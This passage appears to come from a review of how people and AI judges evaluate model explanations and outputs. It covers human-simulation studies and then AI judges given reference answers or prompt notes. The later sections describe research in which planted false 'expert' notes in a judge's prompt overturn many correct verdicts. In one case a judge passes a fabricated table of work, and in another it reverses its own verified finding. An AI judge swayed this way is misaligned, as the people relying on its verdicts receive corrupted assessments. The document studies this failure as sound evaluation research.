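| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
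|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 62.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Two of the twenty changes are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The 95% margins of error range from 8 to 13 points, so most of the methods could have a useful effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results cautiously.

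Students scored 69.7% in the forward test before they saw any explanations, although always predicting the task's correct answer would have scored only 50%. They may have learned something about the model from the 16 examples, or they may have made some of the same mistakes as the model. Comparing their scores before and after they saw explanations accounts for this, which a single score would not.

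The explanations always came second, which weakens the comparison. By then the students had already studied the examples and answered every test question once, and no group repeated the test without explanations to measure the effect of practice. González and colleagues also criticise the fixed order. They argue too that removing explanations from the test items makes the model too hard to learn, so people rely on their own beliefs instead. Some of Hase and Bansal's students did say they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples. But an explanation on a test item may reveal the model's output, as it did in the Steve Martin review, so researchers have to accept one problem or the other.

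### Ratings, confidence and usefulness

The students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite explanations were among the highest rated for both kinds of data, at 4.5 for reviews and 5.1 for income records, but had no clear effect on how well people predicted the model.

Hase and Bansal then compared the ratings in the counterfactual test with the predictions that followed. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For income records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero, so there is no good evidence that higher-rated explanations helped more, though a modest relationship is possible.

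The students knew the right answers when they gave these ratings and had been told to ignore whether the model was correct. They still rated explanations of correct outputs slightly higher, by 0.3 points for reviews and 0.45 for income records. Hase and Bansal found neither difference significant and concluded that the students had rated explanations on their quality, but both differences are in the same direction as those Pafla and colleagues found.

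Confidence can mislead in the same way. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people an answer to a yes-or-no question from GPT-4, a language model presented as a "robot", and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

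These participants could also predict without the explanation by assuming that the robot would give the same answer again. This worked well when the second question was nearly a paraphrase of the first, but badly when it reversed an assumption. On questions that reversed an assumption, participants scored 36% without explanations and 40% with them. Hong and Roth describe cases in which a plausible detail in the explanation led someone to abandon a correct prediction.

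### Hiding the task

Researchers can try to keep people from using their knowledge of the task to predict a model by not telling them what the task is. Gonzalez and Søgaard (2020) did this in *The Reverse Turing Test for Evaluating Interpretability Methods on Unknown Tasks*, which tested how well people could imitate a machine. Participants saw texts and labels and had to work out what connected them.

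The 30 participants all had at least an undergraduate education and some knowledge of computer science. They knew the purpose of two of the classifiers, which detected sentiment and hate speech, but not of the other three. One of these sorted sentences into six groups by length, another identified whether the main verb was in the past or present tense, and the third identified whether the subject was singular or plural.

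In each session, participants practised on 25 examples, guessing the model's output and then seeing it, and then predicted 15 more without feedback. Depending on the condition, they saw the text plain, with the three words that LIME rated most important highlighted, or with random highlights. Within each task, three groups of participants completed all three conditions, using a different batch of examples for each. The batches rotated between groups so that neither able participants nor an easy batch could favour one condition. The highlights were in shades of grey because LIME's usual colours would have revealed the label.

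The known tasks also had balanced examples, and Gonzalez and Søgaard deliberately left their classifiers untuned. If a classifier had agreed with people nearly all the time, it would have been impossible to tell whether someone was predicting its output or guessing the right answer. A trial run with one person, using only the classifiers' errors, showed how strongly the right answer influences predictions. Before practising, this person correctly predicted 40% of the sentiment outputs and 37% of the hate speech outputs, which is worse than chance. After practice, the scores were 55% and 53%.

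These are the main results, as the percentage of outputs that participants predicted correctly:

| Task | Plain text | With LIME | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (known) | 55.7 | 69.4 | Yes |
| Hate speech (known) | 56.2 | 71.5 | Yes |
| Sentence length (hidden) | 47.0 | 31.0 | Yes |
| Subject number (hidden) | 50.0 | 43.0 | No |
| Tense (hidden) | 54.2 | 58.1 | No |

LIME also cut the time people spent on the known tasks by roughly 40 to 50%, but did not significantly change the time they spent on the hidden ones. Gonzalez and Søgaard conclude that the standard test is biased, because LIME appears helpful only when people can use their own beliefs, and that hiding the task makes evaluation more reliable.

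Participants brought their own beliefs about the right answer to the task. When they saw plain text, their predictions matched the right answer 76.7% of the time for sentiment and 70.6% for hate speech, far more often than they matched the model. If exactly half the items were errors, these figures imply that participants predicted about 82% of the sentiment classifier's correct outputs and 29% of its errors. With LIME, these figures rise to about 99% and 40%. For hate speech, the improvement with LIME came mostly on the errors, from about 36% to 61%, which is hard to explain by people giving the right answer.

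The conclusion about hiding the task is weaker, because no task appeared in both a known and a hidden version. Sentiment differs from subject number in many ways besides what participants knew about it. Individual words carry sentiment, so highlighting "awful" is informative. Highlighting three words can't show how long a sentence is, which is why Gonzalez and Søgaard included that task. LIME might have been just as unhelpful if they had told everyone that the classifier was measuring length.

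LIME also had little opportunity to help on the hidden tasks. People who saw plain text scored 50% on subject number and 54% on tense, about the same as guessing between two labels, so they had apparently learned almost nothing from the 25 examples. They did learn something about sentence length, scoring above the roughly 17% expected from guessing among six groups, but highlighted words could only distract them on that task. Participants in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) found another model just as hard to learn. Although they could edit texts and see how the output and explanation changed, they predicted new outputs only slightly better than chance, with or without explanations.

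The sample is also small. The 1,200 test predictions include only around 100 for each task and condition, so each difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. The measured gain for tense was 3.9 points, but the true gain could be as large as the one measured for sentiment. Gonzalez and Søgaard did not directly test whether the two effects differ, and finding a significant result on only one task does not establish that they do. Their table of results also leaves out the random highlights, which could have shown whether people benefited from LIME's choice of words or from having any words to focus on.

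The gains on known tasks may also arise because readers need some task knowledge to use the explanation. Gonzalez and Søgaard partly acknowledge this when they speculate that LIME works only when approximately correct beliefs supplement it. A grey highlight on "superb" shows a reader that the word mattered, but not which label it favoured. To turn the highlight into a prediction, she needs to know that the classifier detects sentiment and that "superb" is praise. If so, hiding the task from readers removes both a source of bias and knowledge they need.

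A researcher could separate these possibilities by giving two groups the same classifier, texts and highlights, and telling only one group what the classifier does. If LIME helped both groups equally, task knowledge would not explain the gains.

### A model that answers unlike a person

The following year, González and colleagues instead let people know the task but used their rule-following model, which answers with the passage's first match for the question's last word. This model was right on only about 15% of the questions, so knowing the right answer is almost no help in predicting its output. For comparison, they used an ordinary reading-comprehension model, which was right on about 75%.

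They also ran both models on passages containing an extra sentence designed to mislead machines but not people. A total of 123 crowd workers marked the words they expected the model to give as its answer, and saw its actual answer after each attempt. Some saw no highlights, and others saw highlights on the ten words that one of two methods ranked as most important. One method was integrated gradients, whose scattered highlights Pafla and colleagues' participants found unhelpful. The other was plain gradients, which measures how much the output would change if each word changed slightly.

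The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the model output. The percentage that matched the right answer is in brackets.

| Model and passages | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, ordinary passages | 45 (46) | 84 (88) | 79 (81) |
| Ordinary model, misleading sentence | 38 (48) | 52 (35) | 49 (60) |
| Last-word model, ordinary passages | 16 (48) | 58 (22) | 69 (6) |
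| Last-word model, misleading sentence | 12 (34) | 63 (18) | 72 (15) |

Without highlights, people never worked out the last-word rule, even though they saw the model's answer every time. They gave the right answer three times as often as they gave the model's. With plain gradient highlights, they predicted 69% of the model's outputs and gave the right answer only 6% of the time, so the highlights led people to set their own reading aside.

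For the ordinary model, highlights raised the share of right answers as much as the share of correct predictions. They marked the words that mattered most for where the model's answer began and ended, so they probably helped people find the answer in the passage. Much of the gain from 45% to 84% may have come from this help, in which case it is little evidence of whether people understood the model.

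The best method also changed with the model. Integrated gradients did better for the ordinary model, by 84% to 79%, and plain gradients did better for the last-word model, by 69% to 58%. A researcher who had tested only the ordinary model would have recommended integrated gradients. González and colleagues report that the 11-point gap is statistically significant but make no such claim about the 5-point gap.

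The reversal depends on discarding the first 15 of the 35 questions each person answered. The researchers treated these as training after noticing that accuracy with highlights improved at around that point. When they kept all 35, plain gradients were ahead in every condition, by 82% to 71% for the ordinary model and by 64% to 34% for the last-word model. Discarding practice questions is reasonable, but the researchers chose the cut-off after looking at the results, and a different one might have put a different method ahead.

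A weaker version of the finding holds with or without the early questions. Switching from the ordinary model to the last-word model shifted the comparison towards plain gradients by 16 points without those questions and by 19 points with them. So how two methods compare depends on how closely the model's answers resemble a person's. The raw scores also suggest that people needed more practice to use integrated gradients, so the length of the training phase could determine which method does better.

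In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better. When choosing between the ordinary model and the last-word model, they were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, and the difference was not significant. González and colleagues then replaced the last-word model with a smaller version of the ordinary one, which scored about 20 points lower on a standard accuracy measure but gave fairly sensible answers. People still chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients, but only 52% of the time with integrated gradients, where chance was 50%.

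González and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of an easy cue, since both models now answered more or less as people would. That can't fully explain it, because people who saw plain gradients made the same comparison with little difficulty. The participants' comments point to a simpler reason. When asked how the worse model would fail, people who saw integrated gradients complained about irrelevant words in half of their responses, compared with about 15% for plain gradients.

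Nobody checked whether those words were irrelevant to the models. González and colleagues say that integrated gradients may have been the more faithful method, and that an engineer might have made better use of it. If so, the crowd workers did badly because the highlights showed them words that the models relied on but people would not.

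## Spotting model errors: when knowing the answer misleads and when it is needed

An evaluator who can predict a model's answers may still fail to notice when they are wrong. She may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, or she may be too ready to call an answer right. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate these two causes.

### How readily people accept a model's answer

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, showed crowd workers a photograph of a bird with an explanation of how an image classifier had identified it, and asked how confident they were that the classifier was right. The researchers hid the species names, which few non-experts would have known anyway, so the workers had to rely on the explanation. Fifty people judged each explanation method. Those shown GradCAM heat-maps thought 72.4% of the correct predictions were correct, but they also thought this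 of 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying how people pick out faint signals, splits such results into two numbers:

sensitivity: *d′* = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: *c* = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct predictions that people accept, and F is the share of incorrect ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means people can't tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, and a negative response bias means they lean towards accepting predictions. For GradCAM, z(H) is 0.595 and z(F) is 0.445, which gives a sensitivity of 0.15 and a response bias of −0.52. For comparison, someone with a sensitivity of 1 and no bias would accept 69% of correct predictions and 31% of incorrect ones.

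The table covers all the methods. BagNet also produces heat-maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the picture to patches of training pictures.

| Method and pictures | Correct accepted (%) | Incorrect accepted (%) | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4 | 67.2 | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6 | 57.6 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2 | 53.6 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
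| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0 | 62.8 | 0.09 | −0.37 |
| GradCAM, everyday objects | 70.8 | 55.2 | 0.42 | −0.34 |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0 | 64.4 | 0.04 | −0.39 |

The last two columns are only illustrative, because they come from group averages and individuals differed widely. Still, participants leaned towards acceptance in every row. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but they had no group without explanations, since people who saw neither an explanation nor a species name would have had nothing to judge. Participants may instead have accepted most predictions just because they expect software to work.

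Palod and colleagues, whose participants judged a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, did include a group that saw only the answer. Their published accuracy figures imply the following:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61 | 53 | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65 | 52 | 0.32 | −0.21 |
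| Full reasoning | 76 | 55 | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Seeing the full reasoning or the one-sided argument made people accept more answers, which supports the idea that explanations persuade. However, most of the extra answers they accepted were right. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the full reasoning were exactly as accurate, at 60.4%, and the two groups differed only in how often they said "right". The group that saw no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted, at 47.3%. With only 25 people in each group, chance could account for many of these differences.

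Kim and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which people saw explanations for four possible labels and tried to pick the correct one. With GradCAM on birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When asked instead which label the classifier had chosen, people identified 53.6% of its wrong choices, so they could often recognize its choice without being able to tell whether it was correct. With BagNet, people did about equally well on both tasks, identifying the correct label 32.0% of the time and the classifier's choice 30.0% of the time.

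In a version with everyday objects, some participants also saw the true name of the object in the picture. Seeing the name lowered their accuracy on the items the classifier got right, from 51.2% to 49.2% with GradCAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that the name drew people towards heat-maps that covered the object neatly, whether or not those were the right ones. The drops are small, but they are in the direction the comparison theory of ratings predicts.

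### Defects that the labels give away

Evaluators who know the task and can see the labels may not need the explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people, most of them with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the classifier's labels and heat-maps, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready for sale and gave a reason.

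In the first condition, the classifier was sound. In the second, the researchers had reset the classifier's last layer of weights, and in the third, they had trained it on random labels. In the fourth, they gave a sound classifier images of breeds it had never learned. These three problems all produce wrong labels. In the fifth condition, each breed had always appeared against one background during training, such as a canyon for beagles. Such a classifier can label a beagle correctly as long as the background is a canyon.

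Participants rejected the models whose labels were wrong. The median rating for the model trained on random labels was 1 or 2, depending on the heat-map method, and participants overwhelmingly cited the labels as their reason. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three heat-map methods, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. With integrated gradients, its mean rating was higher than the sound model's (3.05 compared with 2.81).

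Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely primarily on the labels. That fits the three defects that made the labels wrong, where testers who knew dog breeds had no reason to look further. It doesn't show that people ignore heat-maps when the labels look right. With two of the methods, the background model's median rating was two points lower than the sound model's, and most participants said that its heat-maps did not highlight what they expected. The heat-maps apparently made participants suspicious of the model but did not convince them that it was defective.

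When a defect makes a model's outputs visibly wrong, a study that asks people to find it mostly tests whether they know the right answers. Explanations matter most when a defect leaves the outputs looking right, but seeing the right answer then encourages people to approve the model. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might behave differently on a task they know nothing about.

Even then, a highlighted canyon is suspicious only to an evaluator who knows that canyons are irrelevant to identifying beagles. A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), concludes that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible but irrelevant signal if the evaluator knows about the signal in advance. When the evaluator did not know what to look for, the methods tested could not conclusively detect it.

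### Explanations designed for checking

In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) designed explanations to help people check answers that a system finds in a passage. Each explanation marks the sentence that supports the answer and links phrases in the question to phrases in that sentence that refer to the same thing. Suppose the question is who wrote the film "Howl's Moving Castle", and the passage names Hayao Miyazaki as the film's writer and Diana Wynne Jones as having written the novel. To justify the answer "Jones", the explanation would have to link the film to the novel, which a reader could see is a mistake.

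The researchers divided 354 raters into three groups and showed them answers from a pool of 50 right and 50 wrong ones. Raters who saw only the answer caught about 45% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the supporting sentence highlighted caught 47.1%, and those who saw the full explanation caught 49.7%. After adjusting for differences between raters and between questions, the gain from the full explanation was statistically convincing, but the evidence for a gain from the highlighted sentence alone was weaker. In the same analysis, full explanations made raters slightly worse at recognising right answers, although the raw figures were almost identical (90.6% with them and 90.4% without).

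All the raters knew that the system was wrong about half the time, but they still accepted roughly 71% of its answers. Their sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.17 with the answer alone, 1.36 with one highlighted sentence and 1.31 with the full explanation. The highlighted sentence helped about as much as the full explanation, which mainly made raters a little more willing to call an answer wrong.

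This was also close to a best case, because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand to imitate a hypothetical system. The result suggests that people catch a few more errors when they can see how an answer is supposed to follow from the text, but it doesn't show whether a real model's reasons would help them.

A recent study of written reasoning found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people reasoning from the language model GPT-5 in six formats, and planted a single error in some of the texts. Participants had to locate the error and name its type, which made it harder to score well just by being suspicious of every text. They preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step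 reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they also reported errors in sound reasoning more often.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model depended most on whether they agreed with its output, even when its reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed and trusted more caught fewer errors, but the study can't establish which came first, since missing an error could also lead someone to agree. It also found low detection of errors of omission, perhaps because readers fill in missing steps themselves. If so, knowing the subject well could make these omissions harder to notice.

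### Why catching errors takes knowledge of the task

Knowledge of the task can distort evaluators' judgements, but Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that evaluators also need it. They distinguish three things a person may understand: the correct label for each input, *f*(*x*); the model's label, *g*(*x*); and whether the model is wrong, meaning *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*). They use "intuition" to mean any knowledge or belief about the particular task, such as what the words in a film review mean.

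Their first theorem concerns a person who can't see the model's label. An explanation calculated from the model carries information about the model, so it can help her predict the label even if she knows nothing about the task. Forward simulation measures this ability.

The second theorem concerns a person who can see the label. If she also knows the right answer, she can compare the two, and she needs no explanation to detect an error. If she doesn't know it, the explanation *E* could help only by carrying information about the right answer *y*. But *E* is calculated from the model and the input, so once these are fixed it adds nothing:

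P(*y* | *x*, *g*, *E*) = P(*y* | *x*, *g*)

According to the theorem, if a person has no intuitions about the task, explanations can't improve her understanding of the right answer or of the model's errors beyond what the label provides. Her best policy is then to accept whatever the model says.

Chen, Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of characters with the sports label. But it can't judge whether the connection makes sense because, unlike a human reader, it doesn't know what basketball is.

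The argument assumes that the explanation comes from the model alone and that the model has no unused information that would improve its label. The theorems concern single cases and describe the most a rational person could learn. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat-map, which marks punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would help even the alien. It does not contradict the theorem, because nobody could produce it without information about the right answers.

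A model's confidence is a harder case for the theorem. It comes from the model alone, and low confidence often accompanies errors, so someone who knows nothing about the topic could use it as a warning. The equation doesn't rule this out, because it holds the whole model fixed, while a real evaluator sees only the label and can still learn more about the model. The theorem is most convincing for explanations such as highlighted words, which people have to interpret using what they know about the subject.

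Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw two facts about the person, along with an invented model's prediction and which fact had supposedly mattered most to it. One group knew that the facts were age and education, while the other saw them labelled "feature A" and "feature B". Hiding what the facts were increased the share of predictions that people agreed with from 54.3% to 70.6%.

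Seventy people believed that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. They agreed with the model 90.7% of the time when its prediction matched their beliefs and its explanation cited education. Agreement fell to 83.6% when the explanation for the same predictions cited age, and it was 25% or lower when the prediction itself went against their beliefs. The explanation affected agreement much less than the prediction did.

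Chen, Feng and colleagues say that their experiment does not directly test the theorems. It measured agreement with predictions the researchers had made up, so participants could not get better at detecting errors. It shows that people use their prior knowledge, which may be wrong, to decide whether to agree with a model.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, doubt that this kind of knowledge helps much in practice. A model can make a bad decision for a believable reason, so its explanation gives no sign of the error. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject the right answer. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

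They give the example of a maze. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check the path much faster than they could find one, and it doesn't matter how the AI found it. If the path runs through a wall, the check shows that the path is wrong, but not that the maze has no way out. To check which of three exits is nearest, a person would need the shortest path to each, so a path to one exit would be little use.

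Whether highlighted words help a reader verify an answer depends on the task. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a single sentence in a trusted source stating that he was born in Ulm. Highlighted praise in a film review does little to confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In all five cases where the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, the team did better. In 21 cases, including HIVE, the explanations did not allow this and the team did no better. In the other three, the team did better with or without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so hindsight could have influenced borderline decisions. A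 firmer test would have people classify the explanations without knowing the results.

This position is closer to the theory of intuitions than it first appears, because someone checking a path through a maze has to know what counts as a valid path, as Fok and Weld acknowledge. Their claim that faithfulness is largely irrelevant is also limited to individual decisions, where a made-up justification is good enough if it lets a person confirm the answer. They don't extend it to debugging or auditing, where a faithful explanation may show how a model will behave on new cases.

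In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 participants to think aloud to observe how people use their knowledge. Some participants predicted people's incomes from census records, and others predicted people's professions from short biographies. They first did 16 cases alone, then repeated them with an AI that was right on ten. For half of the cases, they saw how much each feature or word had counted towards the AI's prediction. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's predictions and the true answers for those two cases.

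Participants overruled the AI for three reasons. Some had a strong opinion about the answer, like the person who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot. Some disagreed with the weight the AI gave to a feature. Others saw a sign that the AI was unreliable, such as wrong answers on both similar cases.

The averages below are percentages of correct decisions. The AI alone scored 62.5% on the same cases.

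| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| AI with feature weights | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| AI with similar cases | 71.1 | 71.2 |

The difference was largest when the AI was wrong about a profession that participants had identified correctly on their own. They kept their right answer 75% of the time when shown similar cases and 41% of the time when shown feature weights. These percentages come from only 20 and 17 decisions, and Chen, Liao and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory. The AI's predictions always came with an explanation, so the study can't show whether the feature weights misled people or merely failed to stop them from following the AI.

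The result fits the second theorem. Feature weights come from the model alone, but similar cases include true answers, which provide the outside information that is missing according to the theorem. They don't reveal the answer to the case being judged. Anyone who copied the true answer of the nearest case would have scored 63% on income and 60% on professions, so participants must have added some judgement of their own.

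### Different knowledge for different jobs

Hiding the task from evaluators may make forward simulation a fairer test, but when they have to spot errors, it may leave them able to follow the model's reasons with no grounds for rejecting them.

Hiding the right answer from evaluators is a separate decision from hiding the task. It makes sense in an experiment on whether explanations help people catch errors. But in everyday quality control, the aim is to catch as many wrong outputs as possible, and hiding the answer removes the best check available.

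A list of correct breeds does not help a tester see that the dog classifier relies on backgrounds, and it may reassure her that the classifier works. To spot the problem, she needs to know what a beagle looks like and that the scenery behind it should not matter. She does need the correct answers to catch ordinary mislabelling, so no single blinding rule can serve both purposes.

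## AI judges that are given an answer or an earlier verdict

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's work. Whoever runs the evaluation writes a prompt containing the task, the work and instructions, and the judge replies with a verdict or a score. *VerifyBench* (2025), for example, includes a prompt with instructions to read a mathematics problem and a solution, write an analysis, and finish with "yes" or "no". Some judges can also run code, query a database or search the web before they decide.

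Prompts often tell the judge more than this. They may include a reference answer (the output that the test's builder considers correct), a rubric that names an expected failure, an earlier judge's score, or a reviewer's note. Researchers can't control what a judge learned in training, but they can run the same judge on the same work with and without a single sentence in the prompt, which is much harder to do with people.

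### Grading with a reference answer

AI judges, like people, have trouble recognising a wrong answer when they don't have the right one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and their responses. Without a reference, the judges gave generous ratings that varied from run to run, because most responses look good in isolation.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) used 1,200 responses labelled by people, including answers to finance questions. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the paper, AI judges did badly at grading answers to questions they could not answer themselves, and giving them reference answers written by people brought their grades much closer to those of human graders.

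A reference answer helps an AI judge only if it is right. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges answered each question themselves and then used their own answer as the reference. They graded better when that answer was right, especially at spotting wrong answers, and worse when it was wrong, because they could then penalise correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges given only a reference also give low scores to correct answers missing from it, and that averaging several judges does not remove an error they all share.

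*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* examines methods that use a few true answers to correct a large number of AI verdicts. It shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can reduce the number of true answers needed by more than half.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow the reference they are given. They told 13 judges to grade answers against the reference, then replaced the true reference with a false one. For each question, the judges saw one answer that matched the reference and one that did not. The table shows how often some of the judges correctly graded answers to science questions when the false reference was a random answer of the same type.

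| Judge | True reference (%) | False reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

A judge that marked everything incorrect would score 50%. Llama scored less, so it must sometimes have accepted an answer that contradicted the reference. The largest drops came when the answer matched the false reference and the judge rejected it anyway. When the researchers used a false reference that the judge believed, the drop almost disappeared. The judges could follow the instruction, but often did not when the reference conflicted with their beliefs. Asking them to reason step by step did not solve the problem, although the two models in the table built to reason before answering did much better.

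A judge that ignores a false reference could be useful when an answer key contains mistakes. But a researcher who supplies a reference expects the scores to measure agreement with it, and couldn't tell from the scores that the judge had used its own answer instead.

### One false note from an expert

An AI judge may be given a reference that shows what a good answer looks like, or a reviewer's note that may state what verdict to reach. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that can check the facts themselves would resist a false note.

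The judges had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. The five datasets covered databases, file systems, web research, command-line work and software bugs. Automatic checks established whether each attempt had succeeded. Each of four judges first graded about 980 attempts three times, and the researchers took the majority of its three verdicts on each attempt. The judge then graded the same attempts three more times with an added note that contradicted its majority verdict. According to the note, a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt and had determined "with confidence" that the agent had met all the requirements, or that it had left some unmet.

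| Judge | Accuracy without note (%) | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1 | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 67.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5 | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62.8 |

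Brown and colleagues' headline figure is that a false note overturns up to 40% of correct verdicts, which matches Opus 4.7's average across the five datasets. Rates for individual judges on individual datasets ranged from 3% to 77%, but the 77% comes from only 47 verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 produced the attempts in the two datasets on software bugs and command-line work, so its low rates there may partly reflect a preference for its own work.

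The accuracy figures in the last column include the wrong verdicts that the note corrected. If the note had appeared only when the judge was right, Opus 4.7's accuracy would have fallen to 47.0%, and it would have gone from the most accurate of the four judges to the least.

The judges may have been right to defer, because they weren't told that the note was worthless as evidence. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and treats experts as right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree about a yes-or-no question, the chance that the expert is right is (0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.75, so the judge should defer. The table offers some support for this, because all four judges gave up wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones, as they would if they deferred more when their own evidence was weak.

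The defence doesn't work when the judge has already found decisive evidence. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge checked the records and passed the agent with 0.99 confidence. With the note, it made much the same checks, wrote that the database "strongly indicates the migration was completed successfully", and then failed the agent because an expert had said so. Even reasonable deference defeats the purpose of asking a second judge, because the second verdict is no longer independent of the first.

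### How the judges went wrong

In the database case, the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it to agree with the note. Brown and colleagues call this over-trust and distinguish it from two other failures.

A judge hallucinates when it invents evidence or a requirement. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files into the right folders, then failed the agent for working in a backup copy, even though that copy was the folder being evaluated.

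In under-investigation, the judge stops looking too soon. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a 12-row table and analysed that. Without a note, the judge looked at the real data and scored the work 25 out of 100. When a note claimed that the work was complete, the judge looked only at the made-up table and scored the work 95.

Three language models compared each overturned verdict with the judge's run without the note and voted on the type of failure. They attributed 75% of the harmful reversals by Opus, and 67% of those by Sonnet, to over-trust. The other two judges' harmful reversals were spread more evenly across the types of failure. Three people classified 97 of the reversals without seeing the models' labels, and attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The models had chosen hallucination 26 times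 in this sample and the human majority 9 times, so the published share for hallucination is probably too high. Over-trust was the most common failure in both the human and the model labels.

The two Claude judges were also more likely to reverse a correct verdict after a longer investigation, while the other two judges were less likely to. The Claude result doesn't show that investigating longer makes a judge more suggestible, because the researchers did not control how long the judges worked, and unclear cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt.

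### Wording, authority and direction

Even a weak note overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's note. The weak note came from a reviewer who admitted to having only skimmed the attempt and thought the agent "might not" have finished.

To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 which of seven or nine listed types of error were present in failed attempts. They then added notes about the errors and measured what share of the previously unmarked types Sonnet now marked. It marked 65% of them when the note stated that the errors were present, and 22% when the note said that an expert had flagged the errors and that they "should be verified".

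In other versions, the figure was 80% when the claim came from a domain expert, 62% when it had no named source and 38% when it came from another AI judge. Changing "definitely" to "possibly" reduced it from 62% to 22%. Some of the added marks may have been correct, since the attempts had failed and there was no answer key for the types of error. Still, the results suggest that a rubric can name an expected failure fairly safely if it asks the judge to check for it without implying that it occurred.

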